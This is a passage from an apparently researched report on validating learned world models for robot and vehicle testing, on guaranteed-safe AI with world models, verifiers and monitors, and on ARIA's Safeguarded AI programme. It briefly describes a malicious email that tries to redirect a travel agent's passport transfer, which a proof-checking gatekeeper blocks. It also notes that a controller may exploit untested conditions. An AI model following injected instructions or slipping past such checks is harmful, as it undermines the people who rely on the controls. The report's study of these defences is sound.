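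NASA supports its worksheet for modellers by citing studies in which surgical checklists were associated with fewer deaths and complications. The analogy is weak because a surgical team can tick off a known step in seconds, while deciding whether a model holds under new conditions can take months of testing.

Evidence from medical devices suggests that publishing a standard doesn't ensure that companies justify their models. In 2021, three years after ASME published V&V 40, the FDA complained that submissions "often lack a clear rationale" for trusting a model in its context of use (quoted in Lenz 2022, a commentary on a draft of the FDA's guidance). Some of those submissions may have predated the standard or ignored it, so the complaint doesn't show that V&V 40 fails when companies follow it.

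Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. NASA's standard already requires analysts to record each proposed use and to attach a warning when they exceed a limit. If the agency also recorded what happened later, it could learn how often people go outside a model's domain, how large the errors are, and how often a warning changes the decision.

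## Learned world models used to test robots and vehicles

Engineers usually build a driving or robot simulator by hand, specifying the objects, the physics and the sensors. A learned world model replaces much of this work with a neural network trained on video and records of actions. The network takes recent camera images and a robot's next movements, and generates the images its cameras should show next. The robot's controller, the software that chooses its actions, uses these images to choose the next movements, and the process repeats until the task ends. Developers can then count how often the controller succeeds without running a real machine, or train a new controller in the same way.

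In a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, divide world models by function:

- *Renderers* generate images or video of a world, such as a view of a planned hospital wing.
- *Simulators* model the geometry, materials and physics underneath, so they can show the effect of a change.
- *Planners* choose what a machine should do next.

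Most of the models in this section generate video, as renderers do, but developers use them as simulators. The models are trained to produce plausible images, but testing a robot or vehicle requires them to predict the consequences of its actions correctly. The brief warns against confusing plausibility with correctness.

### What developers gain

Waymo (2026) argues for learned simulation by describing its own world model, which generates both camera images and lidar data (distances measured by laser). Its engineers can replay a recorded drive with different steering, or type a request for something almost impossible to record in large numbers, such as a tornado, an elephant or a truck facing the wrong way. The announcement does not compare simulated results with real ones. Such a comparison becomes harder to make as events become rarer and simulation more useful, because there is less real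 data to check against.

A simulated failure can be useful even if nobody knows how accurate the model is, because engineers can try to reproduce it in the real world. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's video generator Veo to simulate a two-armed robot and searched for dangerous behaviour. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on scissors lying on the keyboard. The researchers reproduced both failures with a real robot and props. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence about the robot's safety, because the model may not generate failures that would happen in reality.

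### Comparisons with real robots

Choromanski and colleagues also compared eight versions of a controller on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a lunch box. People judged whether each eight-second attempt succeeded. The world model ranked the eight versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. The researchers then changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and built matching scenes in the laboratory. The model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble. Its predictions for these changes correlated at 0.86 with the real success rates, but this figure is based on only a handful of points. The study used more than 1,600 real trials.

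In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) tested a robot that clears a table, putting utensils in one bin and rubbish in another. They also tested a task absent from the training data, in which the two destinations were swapped. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six general-purpose controllers in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*. *Physical Canvas* (2026) describes a model that combines vision with touch.

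| Study | Controllers | Real trials | Agreement with real success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues, familiar scenes | 8 | 80 combinations of scene and instruction | Accurate ranking, rates too low |
| Tseng and colleagues, familiar task | 4 | 36 or 37 per controller | Correlation of 0.98 |
| Tseng and colleagues, new task | 3 | 36 or 37 per controller | Correlation of 0.87 |
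| Tu and colleagues | 6 | 90 per controller | Correlation of 0.98 |
| *Physical Canvas* | 3, on 4 tasks | 60 per controller and task | Average correlation of 0.89 |

Some of these figures are less impressive than they look. Tseng and colleagues scored each controller on following the instruction, lifting the object and placing it, then calculated one correlation across all controllers and criteria. Every controller scored lower on lifting than on following instructions, and lower still on placing. Predicting the average score on each criterion for every controller would therefore give a correlation of 0.79 on the familiar task and 0.74 on the new one, without distinguishing between controllers. The world model clearly beats this baseline on the familiar task, but by less on the new one.

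Tu and colleagues replayed the real robot's recorded actions in their model instead of letting the controller react to the generated images. Those actions contain clues about what happened, since a robot that drops a cup may reach for it again. When Tseng and colleagues tried both methods, replaying recorded actions gave a much higher correlation on the new task (0.96 instead of 0.87) but a slightly lower one on the familiar task. The 0.98 that Tu and colleagues report may therefore overstate how well their model would do if the controller reacted to its images.

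### Comparisons with real vehicles

Driving companies have published less. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares six versions of a driving controller in the learned world model and in real vehicles. The rankings matched. The correlations were −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking, presumably negative because one test counts good outcomes and the other bad ones. With only six versions, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.99 to −0.24.

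*X-World 1.6* (2026) reports that road testers noticed better driving after the driving system was trained in its world model, but gives no quantitative road results. The British company Wayve says early studies show that tests in its GAIA-3 model closely match real driving, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. EVMagz reports that Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to find out whether such models are good enough for formal safety evaluation.

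### Ranking controllers and predicting failure rates

A high correlation between predicted and real failure rates can help a developer choose the better of two controllers. But a regulator deciding whether to allow a controller on the road needs to know how often it will fail, which the correlation doesn't measure. Suppose three controllers fail in 1%, 2% and 3% of real trials, and the model predicts 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. The correlation is a perfect 1, but every predicted rate is a tenth of the real one. Tseng and colleagues are therefore mistaken in describing the correlation as a measure of "absolute calibration".

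*ProWorld* (2026) provides a real example. Across 12 pairs of controller and task, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with real success rates. The line that best fits the results, in percentages, is

predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5

The model would therefore predict a 19% success rate for a controller that actually succeeds 10% of the time, and 84% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. It overestimates weak controllers and underestimates strong ones. For a controller that never fails, it would predict a failure rate of about 7%.

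Several other models also overestimate robots' performance. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it tested made tasks easier than they were on the real robot. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared predictions with results from a conventional simulator and found the largest overestimates for the weakest controllers. The likely cause is that robot recordings mostly show successful attempts, so the network learns that a grasp usually ends with the object in the hand. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), the model generated a successful lift of a milk carton despite an instruction stating that the robot would fail to lift it. But Choromanski and colleagues found the opposite error, so a user can't assume that an untested model's predictions are too high.

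Training on recordings of failures can make predicted success rates more accurate. For a controller with a real success rate of 10%, *ProWorld*'s fitted prediction was 26% before its developers added failures to the training data and 19% afterwards. *DreamTrue* (2026) reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, again measured against a conventional simulator. However, *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that training on new failures also lowered the model's ratings of actions that succeed, so a model can become less optimistic without getting much better at telling good actions from bad ones.

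These experiments also provide little evidence about rare failures. In the study by Tseng and colleagues, the best controller placed only 45% of the objects correctly. Even if a controller had succeeded in all 36 real trials, its true failure rate could have been as high as 8%, at 95% confidence. One crash in a million miles is a far lower failure rate than any that has been compared in this way.

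### How and where controllers fail

Two controllers can have the same success rate for different reasons. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether controllers fail in seven world models for the right reasons and under the right conditions. Its main experiment used five controllers and 20 two-armed tasks, with a conventional simulator as the reference.

The best model's success rates correlated with the simulator's at 0.60, compared with 0.94 between repeated runs of the simulator. The researchers calculated these correlations separately for each task, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not raise them. *ProWorld*'s figure of 0.95 combines several tasks, so such differences could have raised it. The models also gave inaccurate rates of planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. These rates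 were off by an average of 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points, compared with 6.1 between repeated runs of the simulator.

The researchers then looked for cases where a small change in the scene sharply reduced a controller's success. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees lowered the success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. They tested all seven models on 60 such pairs of conditions, and 400 of the 420 predictions understated the size of the change. A developer who used these models to map where a controller works could easily miss the point where it starts to fail.

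Results for one model can vary widely between studies. Ctrl-World, an earlier world model, had a correlation of 0.87 on the familiar table-clearing task, 0.33 in *ProWorld*'s comparison with real robots and 0.17 in *WorldFailBench*. The methods differ, but the spread shows why studies should report the tasks and controllers used to calculate a correlation.

### Benchmarks of physical consistency

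Developers also compare world models on standard benchmarks. In their brief, Zhang, Wald and colleagues explain that older benchmarks such as VBench measure visual quality and smoothness. VideoPhy and PhyGenBench test whether generated videos follow everyday physics, and WorldArena adds tests of usefulness for robots. Zhang and colleagues report that leading models still fail to maintain basic physical consistency.

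Scores on these benchmarks can be a poor guide to a model's value as a test environment. *ProWorld* reports that Ctrl-World scores 93 out of 100 for depth and 84 for perspective on WorldArena, but only 48 for moving the robot's arm along the right path. In the same paper, Ctrl-World's predicted success rates had a correlation of only 0.33 with the real ones.

In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several scores for generated robot videos with people's ratings. They joined 324,000 clips from entries to a public competition into complete attempts of 20 to 30 clips each. People rated how well each attempt matched the real robot's, including whether it ended in the same success or failure. A score for keeping objects recognizable had a correlation of 0.88 with these ratings. Scores for steady backgrounds and steady textures had correlations of −0.45 and −0.42, because a completely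 frozen video does well on both. A score for realistic contact between robot and object, which came from an AI judge, had a correlation of −0.11.

Ma and colleagues partly made this mistake themselves when they concluded that adding general videos of physical events gave the best training data. Adding the videos raised the average of seven scores, but the whole gain came from the score for steady textures, and the average of the other six fell slightly.

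Success on simulated robot tasks has a similar weakness. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), an interview with three of the brief's authors, Fei-Fei Li says leading models now get near-perfect scores on such tasks, but their reliability in the real world remains limited.

None of these scores measures the error in a quantity a particular user cares about, such as a car's stopping distance on a wet road. A video of a car stopping in 40 metres can look as natural as one of a car stopping in 60 metres.

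### Training and testing in the same model

The brief also describes a problem with training and testing a vehicle in the same world model. If the model understates how easily cars skid in rain, the vehicle may learn to drive too fast on wet roads and will still pass the test, which contains the same error.

Suppose the vehicle must be able to stop within 40 metres. Ignoring reaction time, its stopping distance is

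d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, μ is the friction between tyres and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the real value of μ is 0.4 but cars in the learned world behave as if it were 0.6. Training then allows speeds of up to 21.7 metres per second (78 kilometres an hour), at which the simulated car stops in exactly 40 metres. The real car would need 60 metres, and would hit an obstacle at 40 metres while still travelling at about 45 kilometres an hour.

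A million more simulated tests would give the same wrong answer. A second world model could make the same error if developers trained it on the same recordings, which contain few examples of skidding. A few braking tests on a wet track would reveal the error.

An error in a world model, such as the wrong friction for wet roads, is more dangerous when a controller is trained in that model, because training rewards anything that works there. A controller trained elsewhere might drive slowly enough in rain that the error never affects it. Good agreement between the model and real driving for that controller therefore doesn't show that the model is reliable for testing a controller trained in it. This matters in practice because *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* and *X-World 1.6* both describe using a world model for training as well as evaluation.

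### Validity for an intended use

Zhang, Wald and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is an adequate basis for policymakers to judge a world model in safety-critical use. They propose asking whether the learned environment is valid for its intended use, with requirements that get stricter as a system comes closer to acting in the real world. Until better methods exist, they want regulators to keep requiring rigorous field tests. They also want independent evaluators to choose the test conditions, because the company whose product is being tested often owns the most useful simulator.

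The comparisons above support the brief's claim about benchmarks. Even a better general benchmark wouldn't be enough, because a model's adequacy depends on the property of interest and the tolerance. The brief's approach resembles the "context of use" for medical devices, but it sets no tolerances and doesn't say how much field testing is enough. The brief discloses that Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google, and that Li runs World Labs, which builds world models. Its criticism of the evidence doesn't obviously serve those companies' interests.

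Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* turns the proposal into questions for anyone who deploys such a system, including where the model stops being reliable and what happens when the system reaches that point. Declaring the model's domain of validity would answer the first question.

No developer seems to have published a complete statement of where a learned world model is valid, although companies may have internal ones. *GAIA-2* (2025), which describes an earlier Wayve model, lists the UK, the US and Germany as countries whose roads the model can generate, but does not state how accurate the results are there. Choromanski and colleagues identify contact with small objects as a weakness, and they tested only eight-second attempts. Tseng and colleagues come closest to a complete statement.

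| Part of a declared domain | What Tseng and colleagues provide |
|---|---|
| Surroundings | One workspace, seen by three cameras |
| Objects | 12 kinds, such as cups, spoons and chip bags |
| Task | Clearing a table, with weaker results when the destinations are swapped |
| Duration | Up to 20 seconds, with more errors expected in much longer runs |
| Properties of interest | Success in following instructions, lifting and placing |
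| Tolerance | None |
| Check during use | Stops a run when the generated images no longer match the robot's commands |

For the last item, the network estimates from the generated images how the robot moved. If the estimate differs too much from the commands, the software ends the run. Without this check, the correlation across both tasks falls from 0.93 to 0.87. But the check doesn't cover the objects the robot handles. If a cup sticks to the gripper in the generated video when a real one would slip, the arm still moves as commanded and the run continues.

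## Domain conditions for world models in guaranteed-safe AI

Developers who test a robot in a learned world model get an estimate of how often it succeeds. Some AI safety researchers want a stronger result, a mathematical guarantee that an AI system's effects will be acceptable. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts:

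- The *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

Any such guarantee depends on the world model's domain of validity, so Dalrymple and colleagues ask for more than good predictions. The model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, if possible, allow for more than can really happen. Its developers must represent where each part applies, or how uncertain it is, because an assumption may hold only some of the time. For the same reason, people should be able to audit the important parts or monitor them while the system runs.

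### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if developers managed to build it. The table's last column adds the evidence needed to support a statement of the model's domain.

| Level | World model | Evidence for its domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | Nobody can test a domain that nobody has stated |
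| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Comparisons with the real system |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which developers test against models made by people | The same comparisons, plus the evidence behind the human-made models |
| 3 | Causal models, possibly machine-made, that human experts have fully audited | The experts' reasons and data for each assumption |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | Evidence for the laws and for the description of the particular machine |
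| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | None |

Level 5 has no world model, so the verifier can only relate a system's outputs to its inputs. It could prove that a program never requests more than 100 volts, but not that 100 volts is harmless. One system can combine levels, for example by using strong models of its own hardware and weaker ones of the people around it.

Level 4 depends on a *sound abstraction*, a simplified model that allows every step a more detailed model can take. If the detailed model can go from state x to state x′, and y is a simplified description of x, then the simplified model must be able to go from y to some y′ that describes x′. Zeigler's homomorphism is stricter, because it requires the two models to agree exactly.

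In the two-zone classroom, at an average of 20 °C, the room warmed by 2.7 or 4.5 degrees an hour depending on which side was hotter, so the average temperature alone failed the test for a homomorphism. A model that allows any rate from 2.7 to 4.5 is still a sound abstraction at that average, provided the two zones differ by no more than 8 degrees.

The most ambitious version of level 4 starts from fundamental physics. Dalrymple and colleagues think there is good reason to believe that current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, such as those where quantum gravity has no relevant effect. They add to the safety specification a requirement that the system never leave the domains where the theories are known to be accurate. The verifier then has to prove both that the system stays in those domains and that it is safe there.

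Fundamental physics is probably the least doubtful part of such a proof. It is harder to describe the particular machine correctly, including its worn brakes and cracked welds, and the laws of physics don't supply that description.

### A domain condition as a contract

A computer can work with a domain condition if its author writes it as an assume-guarantee contract, like those that Braun and colleagues proposed for coupled simulations. Let s be the state of the real system and its surroundings, and let D be the domain. Let M(s) be the set of next states that the model allows when the AI controller acts in state s. The contract has three premises:

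- *Start:* the system starts in D, in a safe state.
- *Conformance:* from every state s in D, the real system's next state is in M(s).
- *Closure:* for every state s in D, all the states in M(s) are safe and in D.

The proof is by induction. The real system starts in D. Whenever it is in a state s in D, its next state is in M(s) by conformance, and by closure that state is safe and also in D. The system therefore stays safe throughout the run.

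A machine can check closure completely, because closure concerns only the model, the controller and the specification, which are all written down. Sensors can check the start, within their margin of error. Conformance remains an empirical claim because it covers every state in D, including those nobody has observed. Monitors like ModelPlex's can catch a violation only when it happens.

*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* notes that reachset conformance, which means that the model can produce every output the real system can, is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the system. A better proof about the model doesn't remove this requirement. If the system can produce an unsafe output that the model can't, a correct proof that the model never produces that output doesn't hold for the system.

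Closure can also fail for part of D. An engineer can then look for a smaller set of states inside D that the controller never lets the system leave, and require the system to start there. External conditions are harder to handle. The verifier can't show that the weather will stay below 35 °C unless the model limits how the weather can change, and that limit also needs evidence as part of conformance.

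### A contract for a cold store

Suppose an AI controller runs a cold store for vaccines, which have to stay between 2 and 8 °C. Once a minute, it chooses a heating or cooling effect u of up to 0.1 °C in either direction. With invented numbers, the model is

T_next = T + u + 0.002(T_out − T) + w

where T is the temperature inside, T_out is the temperature outside, and w is an unknown error of up to 0.04 °C in either direction. The model therefore allows a band of next temperatures instead of predicting a single one. The contract might look like this:

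| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property of interest | Temperature inside, one minute ahead |
| Tolerance | 0.04 °C |
| Influencing factors | Outside temperature, open door, warm new stock |
| Domain D | 2 to 8 °C inside, 10 to 35 °C outside, door shut, no new stock, cooling unit working |
| Evidence | 3,000 independent one-minute tests at 10 to 30 °C outside, with no error above 0.03 °C |
| Extension margin | 0.01 °C, because no test went above 30 °C outside |
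| Guarantee | Every reading is between 2 and 8 °C |
| Monitor | Checks the door, the stock, the unit and the outside temperature, and whether each new reading is in the band that the model allowed |
| Backup | Steers towards 5 °C and calls a person |

The extension margin widens the allowed error from 0.03 to 0.04 °C, much as criticality analysts lower their limit when they extrapolate.

The verifier checks closure at the extreme cases. At 8 °C inside and 35 °C outside, heat leaking in adds 0.054 °C and the error adds at most 0.04 °C. Full cooling removes 0.1 °C, so the next temperature is at most 7.994 °C. At 2 °C inside and 10 °C outside, the next temperature under full heating is at least 2.076 °C. A safe action therefore exists everywhere in D.

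Software can calculate the band for each action the AI controller chooses and replace any action whose band goes past a limit. At 7.9 °C inside and 25 °C outside, leaving the unit off could lead to 7.974 °C, which is acceptable. Heating by 0.05 could lead to 8.024 °C, so the software would replace that choice. The proof then holds for any AI controller, even if nobody understands how the controller works.

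By the same arithmetic, closure would still hold at 38 °C outside, but the contract stops at 35 °C because of the limits of the evidence. Extending it would require more tests or a larger margin. The calculation also assumes an exact thermometer. A real contract would include the sensor's error, as ModelPlex's models do.

The verifier can't prove that nobody will open the door. If one opening warms the store by at most 0.5 °C, the engineer could require the controller to keep the store at or below 7.5 °C while the door is shut, so that a single opening can't take it past 8 °C. A second opening before the store has cooled again could still violate the guarantee.

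Dalrymple and colleagues include a backup system for cases where the world model's assumptions fail, because switching off a controller can be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car. In their design for a self-driving car, monitors check the assumptions about where and when the car operates. If an assumption fails, the backup takes over and meets a smaller safety specification, using a world model with weaker assumptions.

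### How quickly small error rates add up

Dalrymple and colleagues also consider a world model that is occasionally wrong. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a controller that is safe in the model is safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, this is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The true probability can be much higher, since many errors do no harm. If the cold store is at 5 °C, a prediction off by 0.05 °C doesn't endanger the vaccines.

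In the formula, ε must be the probability of an error at a step given that the model has been right so far. If every run of 10,000 steps contains exactly one error, at a random step, the probability of an error at any particular step is still 0.0001, but no run is free of errors.

Someone also has to estimate ε. If the model passes N independent trials without an error, the largest ε consistent with this at 95% confidence is about 3/N, because (1 − 3/N)^N is about 5%. Supporting ε = 0.0001 therefore takes 30,000 error-free trials, and even then the chance of 10,000 steps without an error could be as low as 37%.

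The cold store's 3,000 tests support an ε of 0.001. A day has 1,440 one-minute steps, so the guaranteed probability of a day without a model error is 24%. Guaranteeing a 99% probability of a year without a model error would take about 157 million error-free tests, or 300 years of one-minute readings.

In general, a 99% guarantee for n steps takes about 300n clean trials, which is as much testing as 300 complete runs. If pass-or-fail trials are the only evidence, the proof doesn't reduce the testing needed for a single controller. But the same trials can support guarantees for many controllers, as long as each new one stays in conditions like those tested. Engineers can also use the size of the errors. If all 3,000 errors had been below 0.005 °C, an error above 0.04 °C would probably be much rarer than one in 1,000. How much rarer depends on an assumption about extreme errors that the tests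 can't verify.

The trials also support ε only for conditions like those sampled, so tests on quiet nights are weak evidence about busy mornings. A controller that searches for ways to save electricity may find untested sequences of actions, and an attacker may deliberately create untested conditions.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying the system for a limited time and verifying it again before renewing its permission, which reduces n. With ε = 0.0001, a period of 100 steps gives a 99% guarantee. However, 100 consecutive periods bring the figure back to 37%, unless each renewal uses new evidence to correct the model.

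### Implementations from 2026

AI agents that spend money or send documents are convenient for testing such contracts, because software already records most of what they do. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), an agent must submit a proof with every action. The proof must show that the action meets the agreed constraints in every case that the model of the tool allows. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

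In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a travel agency's agent books a trip for a family. It may commit at most €2,000 and may send a passport only to the consulate. If a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere, the agent can't produce a valid proof, so the Airlock blocks the transfer. They prove by induction that the constraints hold at every instant, whatever the agent tries. They also provide a version of the framework in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

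These constraints apply to the Airlock's records, and two more premises connect them to the world. *Fidelity* means that the records remain a valid description of the world. *Adequacy* means that whenever the records meet the constraints, the world they describe is safe. If a hotel charges a fee that never reaches the records, fidelity fails, and the family can lose more than €2,000 even though every proof was correct.

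A computer can sometimes prove adequacy with simple arithmetic, but fidelity depends on the hotel, the bank and the software between them. Ciliberto and colleagues write that a proof relates a system to a model, "never the model to the world". They propose recording who is responsible for each remaining assumption, and it would be useful to add a field for this to the cold store's contract.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes software that checks contracts while a language-model agent is running. A contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorizations and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. The software records a failed assumption separately from a broken guarantee, so an operator can tell whether the agent or its surroundings caused the problem.

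In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), the world model is a program, and the environment can also be a program. If the model reproduces the environment's rules exactly, its predictions don't drift. The remaining errors come from the specification and from turning observations into symbols. This approach could suit a board game or a ledger, but nobody has a program that reproduces a cold store exactly.

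For physical systems, *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates, with a stated confidence, an upper bound on the difference between the model's average next state and the system's. The bound can vary from state to state, so the cold store's single tolerance could be replaced with a smaller one wherever the model is more accurate.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, train a controller in simulation but approve it only when data from the real environment show, with enough confidence, that it meets its safety limit. They also cap the probability of ever deploying an unsafe controller, over any number of updates. The guarantee doesn't depend on the simulator's accuracy, though a poor simulator means the method needs more real data. The method suits settings where real data are easy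 to collect, but ruling out a rare catastrophe would take far too many trials.

Learned world models still lack most of these links. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that operational assumptions, limits on uncertainty and safety constraints often remain outside the model. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) proposes checking before each action that the observations are recent, that the model applies, and that the backup would still work. For example, a backup that cools the store would fail the last check during a power cut.

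The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) found evidence that monitors can use a model's prediction errors to detect unusual situations. It found no repeated whole-system tests that connect updates to both the safety conditions they must preserve and a tested way to restore a working configuration.

### Whether the world is too complex

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can model the most serious AI threats well enough to prove anything strong about them. To predict precisely how a new virus would affect people, scientists would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Dickson adds that nobody could measure a body's initial state in enough detail. He also argues that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine is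 the one the proof describes.

The essay's best example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so eliminating every software failure would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

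A safety proof often needs only to establish a limit, so the argument goes too far when it treats such a proof as a precise prediction. The cold store's proof, for example, doesn't predict the temperature an hour from now. Likewise, conservation of energy shows that a pendulum released from rest never rises above its starting height, with no need to simulate its path.

A commenter on Dickson's essay makes a similar point about DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which is a much narrower task than predicting what any sequence would do to a body. Such a machine could work from a list of forbidden sequences. The guarantee would then cover only the sequences on the list, and the machine could still make a dangerous one that was missing from it.

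Dickson's points about initial conditions and about matching the proof to the machine are stronger. They cast doubt on the start and conformance premises, and only measurement and inspection can address those doubts. A proof about one cold store doesn't cover another with a weaker compressor, even if both have the same label.

In reply to the complexity objection, Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. This is reasonable while the uncertainty is small. But if the cold store's allowed error rises from 0.04 to 0.07 °C, full cooling can't keep up at 35 °C outside, and the proof fails. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) describes the general trade-off that a model is harder to verify when it accounts for more behaviour. The model's estimate of its uncertainty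 also has to be right. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* points out that well-calibrated probabilities can't make up for a variable the model leaves out.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't follow. A driver can reliably cross a city by reacting to traffic they can't predict. The verifier also has to predict every effect that matters to safety, including side effects that don't matter to the AI system's own plan. And even if the AI system has an excellent model, people may be unable to audit that model.

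They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage, since an unstated assumption contributed to the Ariane accident. But different approaches need different assumptions. A road test of a car's brakes doesn't need a model of tyre friction, although it assumes that other roads will be like the test road.

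Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, takes a middle position, supporting formal verification as part of a portfolio but complaining that many papers substantially over-claim. This seems about right, because proofs are most convincing for narrow properties of systems that engineers designed to be verifiable, and less convincing the more a property depends on the system's surroundings. Dickson accepted that AI would help with the proofs, and Ciliberto and colleagues now write that AI is removing the work historically needed to produce them by hand. This makes closure easier to establish, but establishing conformance still requires measurements.

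### Models of people and institutions

Many of the effects that matter most depend on what people do. Some of the practices from engineering carry over to models of people. A modeller can still name the property of interest, set a tolerance, list the influencing factors and record failed tests. Other practices have no obvious equivalent:

- *Estimates from theory.* The Mach number shows roughly how much error comes from ignoring compressibility. No such number shows how much error comes from ignoring panic in a model of a bank.
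- *Scaled experiments.* Engineers can use dimensionless groups to relate a small test facility to a reactor. Nobody knows which groups would relate a trial in one village to a national economy.
- *Benchmarks.* In a critical experiment, the true multiplication factor is about 1. There is no library of financial crises with known causes and a correct answer for each.

Researchers can withhold countries or past crises from the training data, as they did with the strongest storms, but there are few independent cases to test.

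People can also change their behaviour because of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that once human drivers are used to automated cars, they might drive more aggressively around them. Test results from the first year could then be wrong by the third, even if the cars and roads haven't changed.

For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours, without saying which are likely. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for all of them. Suppose a car needs two seconds to stop, and the model lets pedestrians move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The car must be ready to stop for anyone within 6 metres of its path. This is a cautious model of most pedestrians, but the car could hardly move on a street with a busy pavement. To make the model useful, the engineer has to assume that people on the pavement usually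 stay there, which is another empirical claim about people.

It is often easier to choose a property that doesn't require predicting people. A spending limit protects the family in the travel example without a model of the hotel manager's motives, although it still depends on honest records of what the hotel charged. For questions that do depend on people, such as whether the family will like the hotel, Ciliberto and colleagues have both parties agree in advance on an AI model whose rating counts as the truth. The Airlock can then enforce a minimum rating of 7 out of 10, but the proof covers only the rating, and the family may still dislike the hotel.

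### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. The programme's first director was David "davidad" Dalrymple, a lead author of the 2024 paper. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings, such as energy networks, under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

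In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme in which a specialised team was going to develop AI abilities, and moved its £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and verification. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of those abilities.

ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and made cybersecurity the main focus. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan relied on the idea that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which the rapid progress of AI had proved wrong. Existing application projects continue to their scheduled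 end. One project's team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. The new thesis, which Ammann published in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, keeps several of the domain conditions. It calls for run-time monitoring to check whether new observations are consistent with the mathematical model, and for a modelling language that can express both *Bayesian* uncertainty, which has a probability, and *Knightian* uncertainty, which doesn't. A modeller could then state, for example, that the chance of someone opening the cold store's door in a given minute is between 1% and 5%, and the verifier would have to allow for the whole range.

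Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, people will mainly need to check the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme is about tools for auditing these. For scientific models in fields such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, the thesis suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Consistency is a much weaker goal than the one in the 2024 paper, because a consistent model can still be wrong about the world.

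Cybersecurity is an easier place to start because the system is mostly code that engineers can inspect line by line. Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which formally verified software on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids. A firewall could protect the grid's connections, but it wouldn't test whether a model of the grid remains valid in an unusual storm.

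The thesis still includes a move to cyber-physical systems as the tools mature. Engineers would certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup together. For now, ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists rolling funding for cybersecurity. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications before then.
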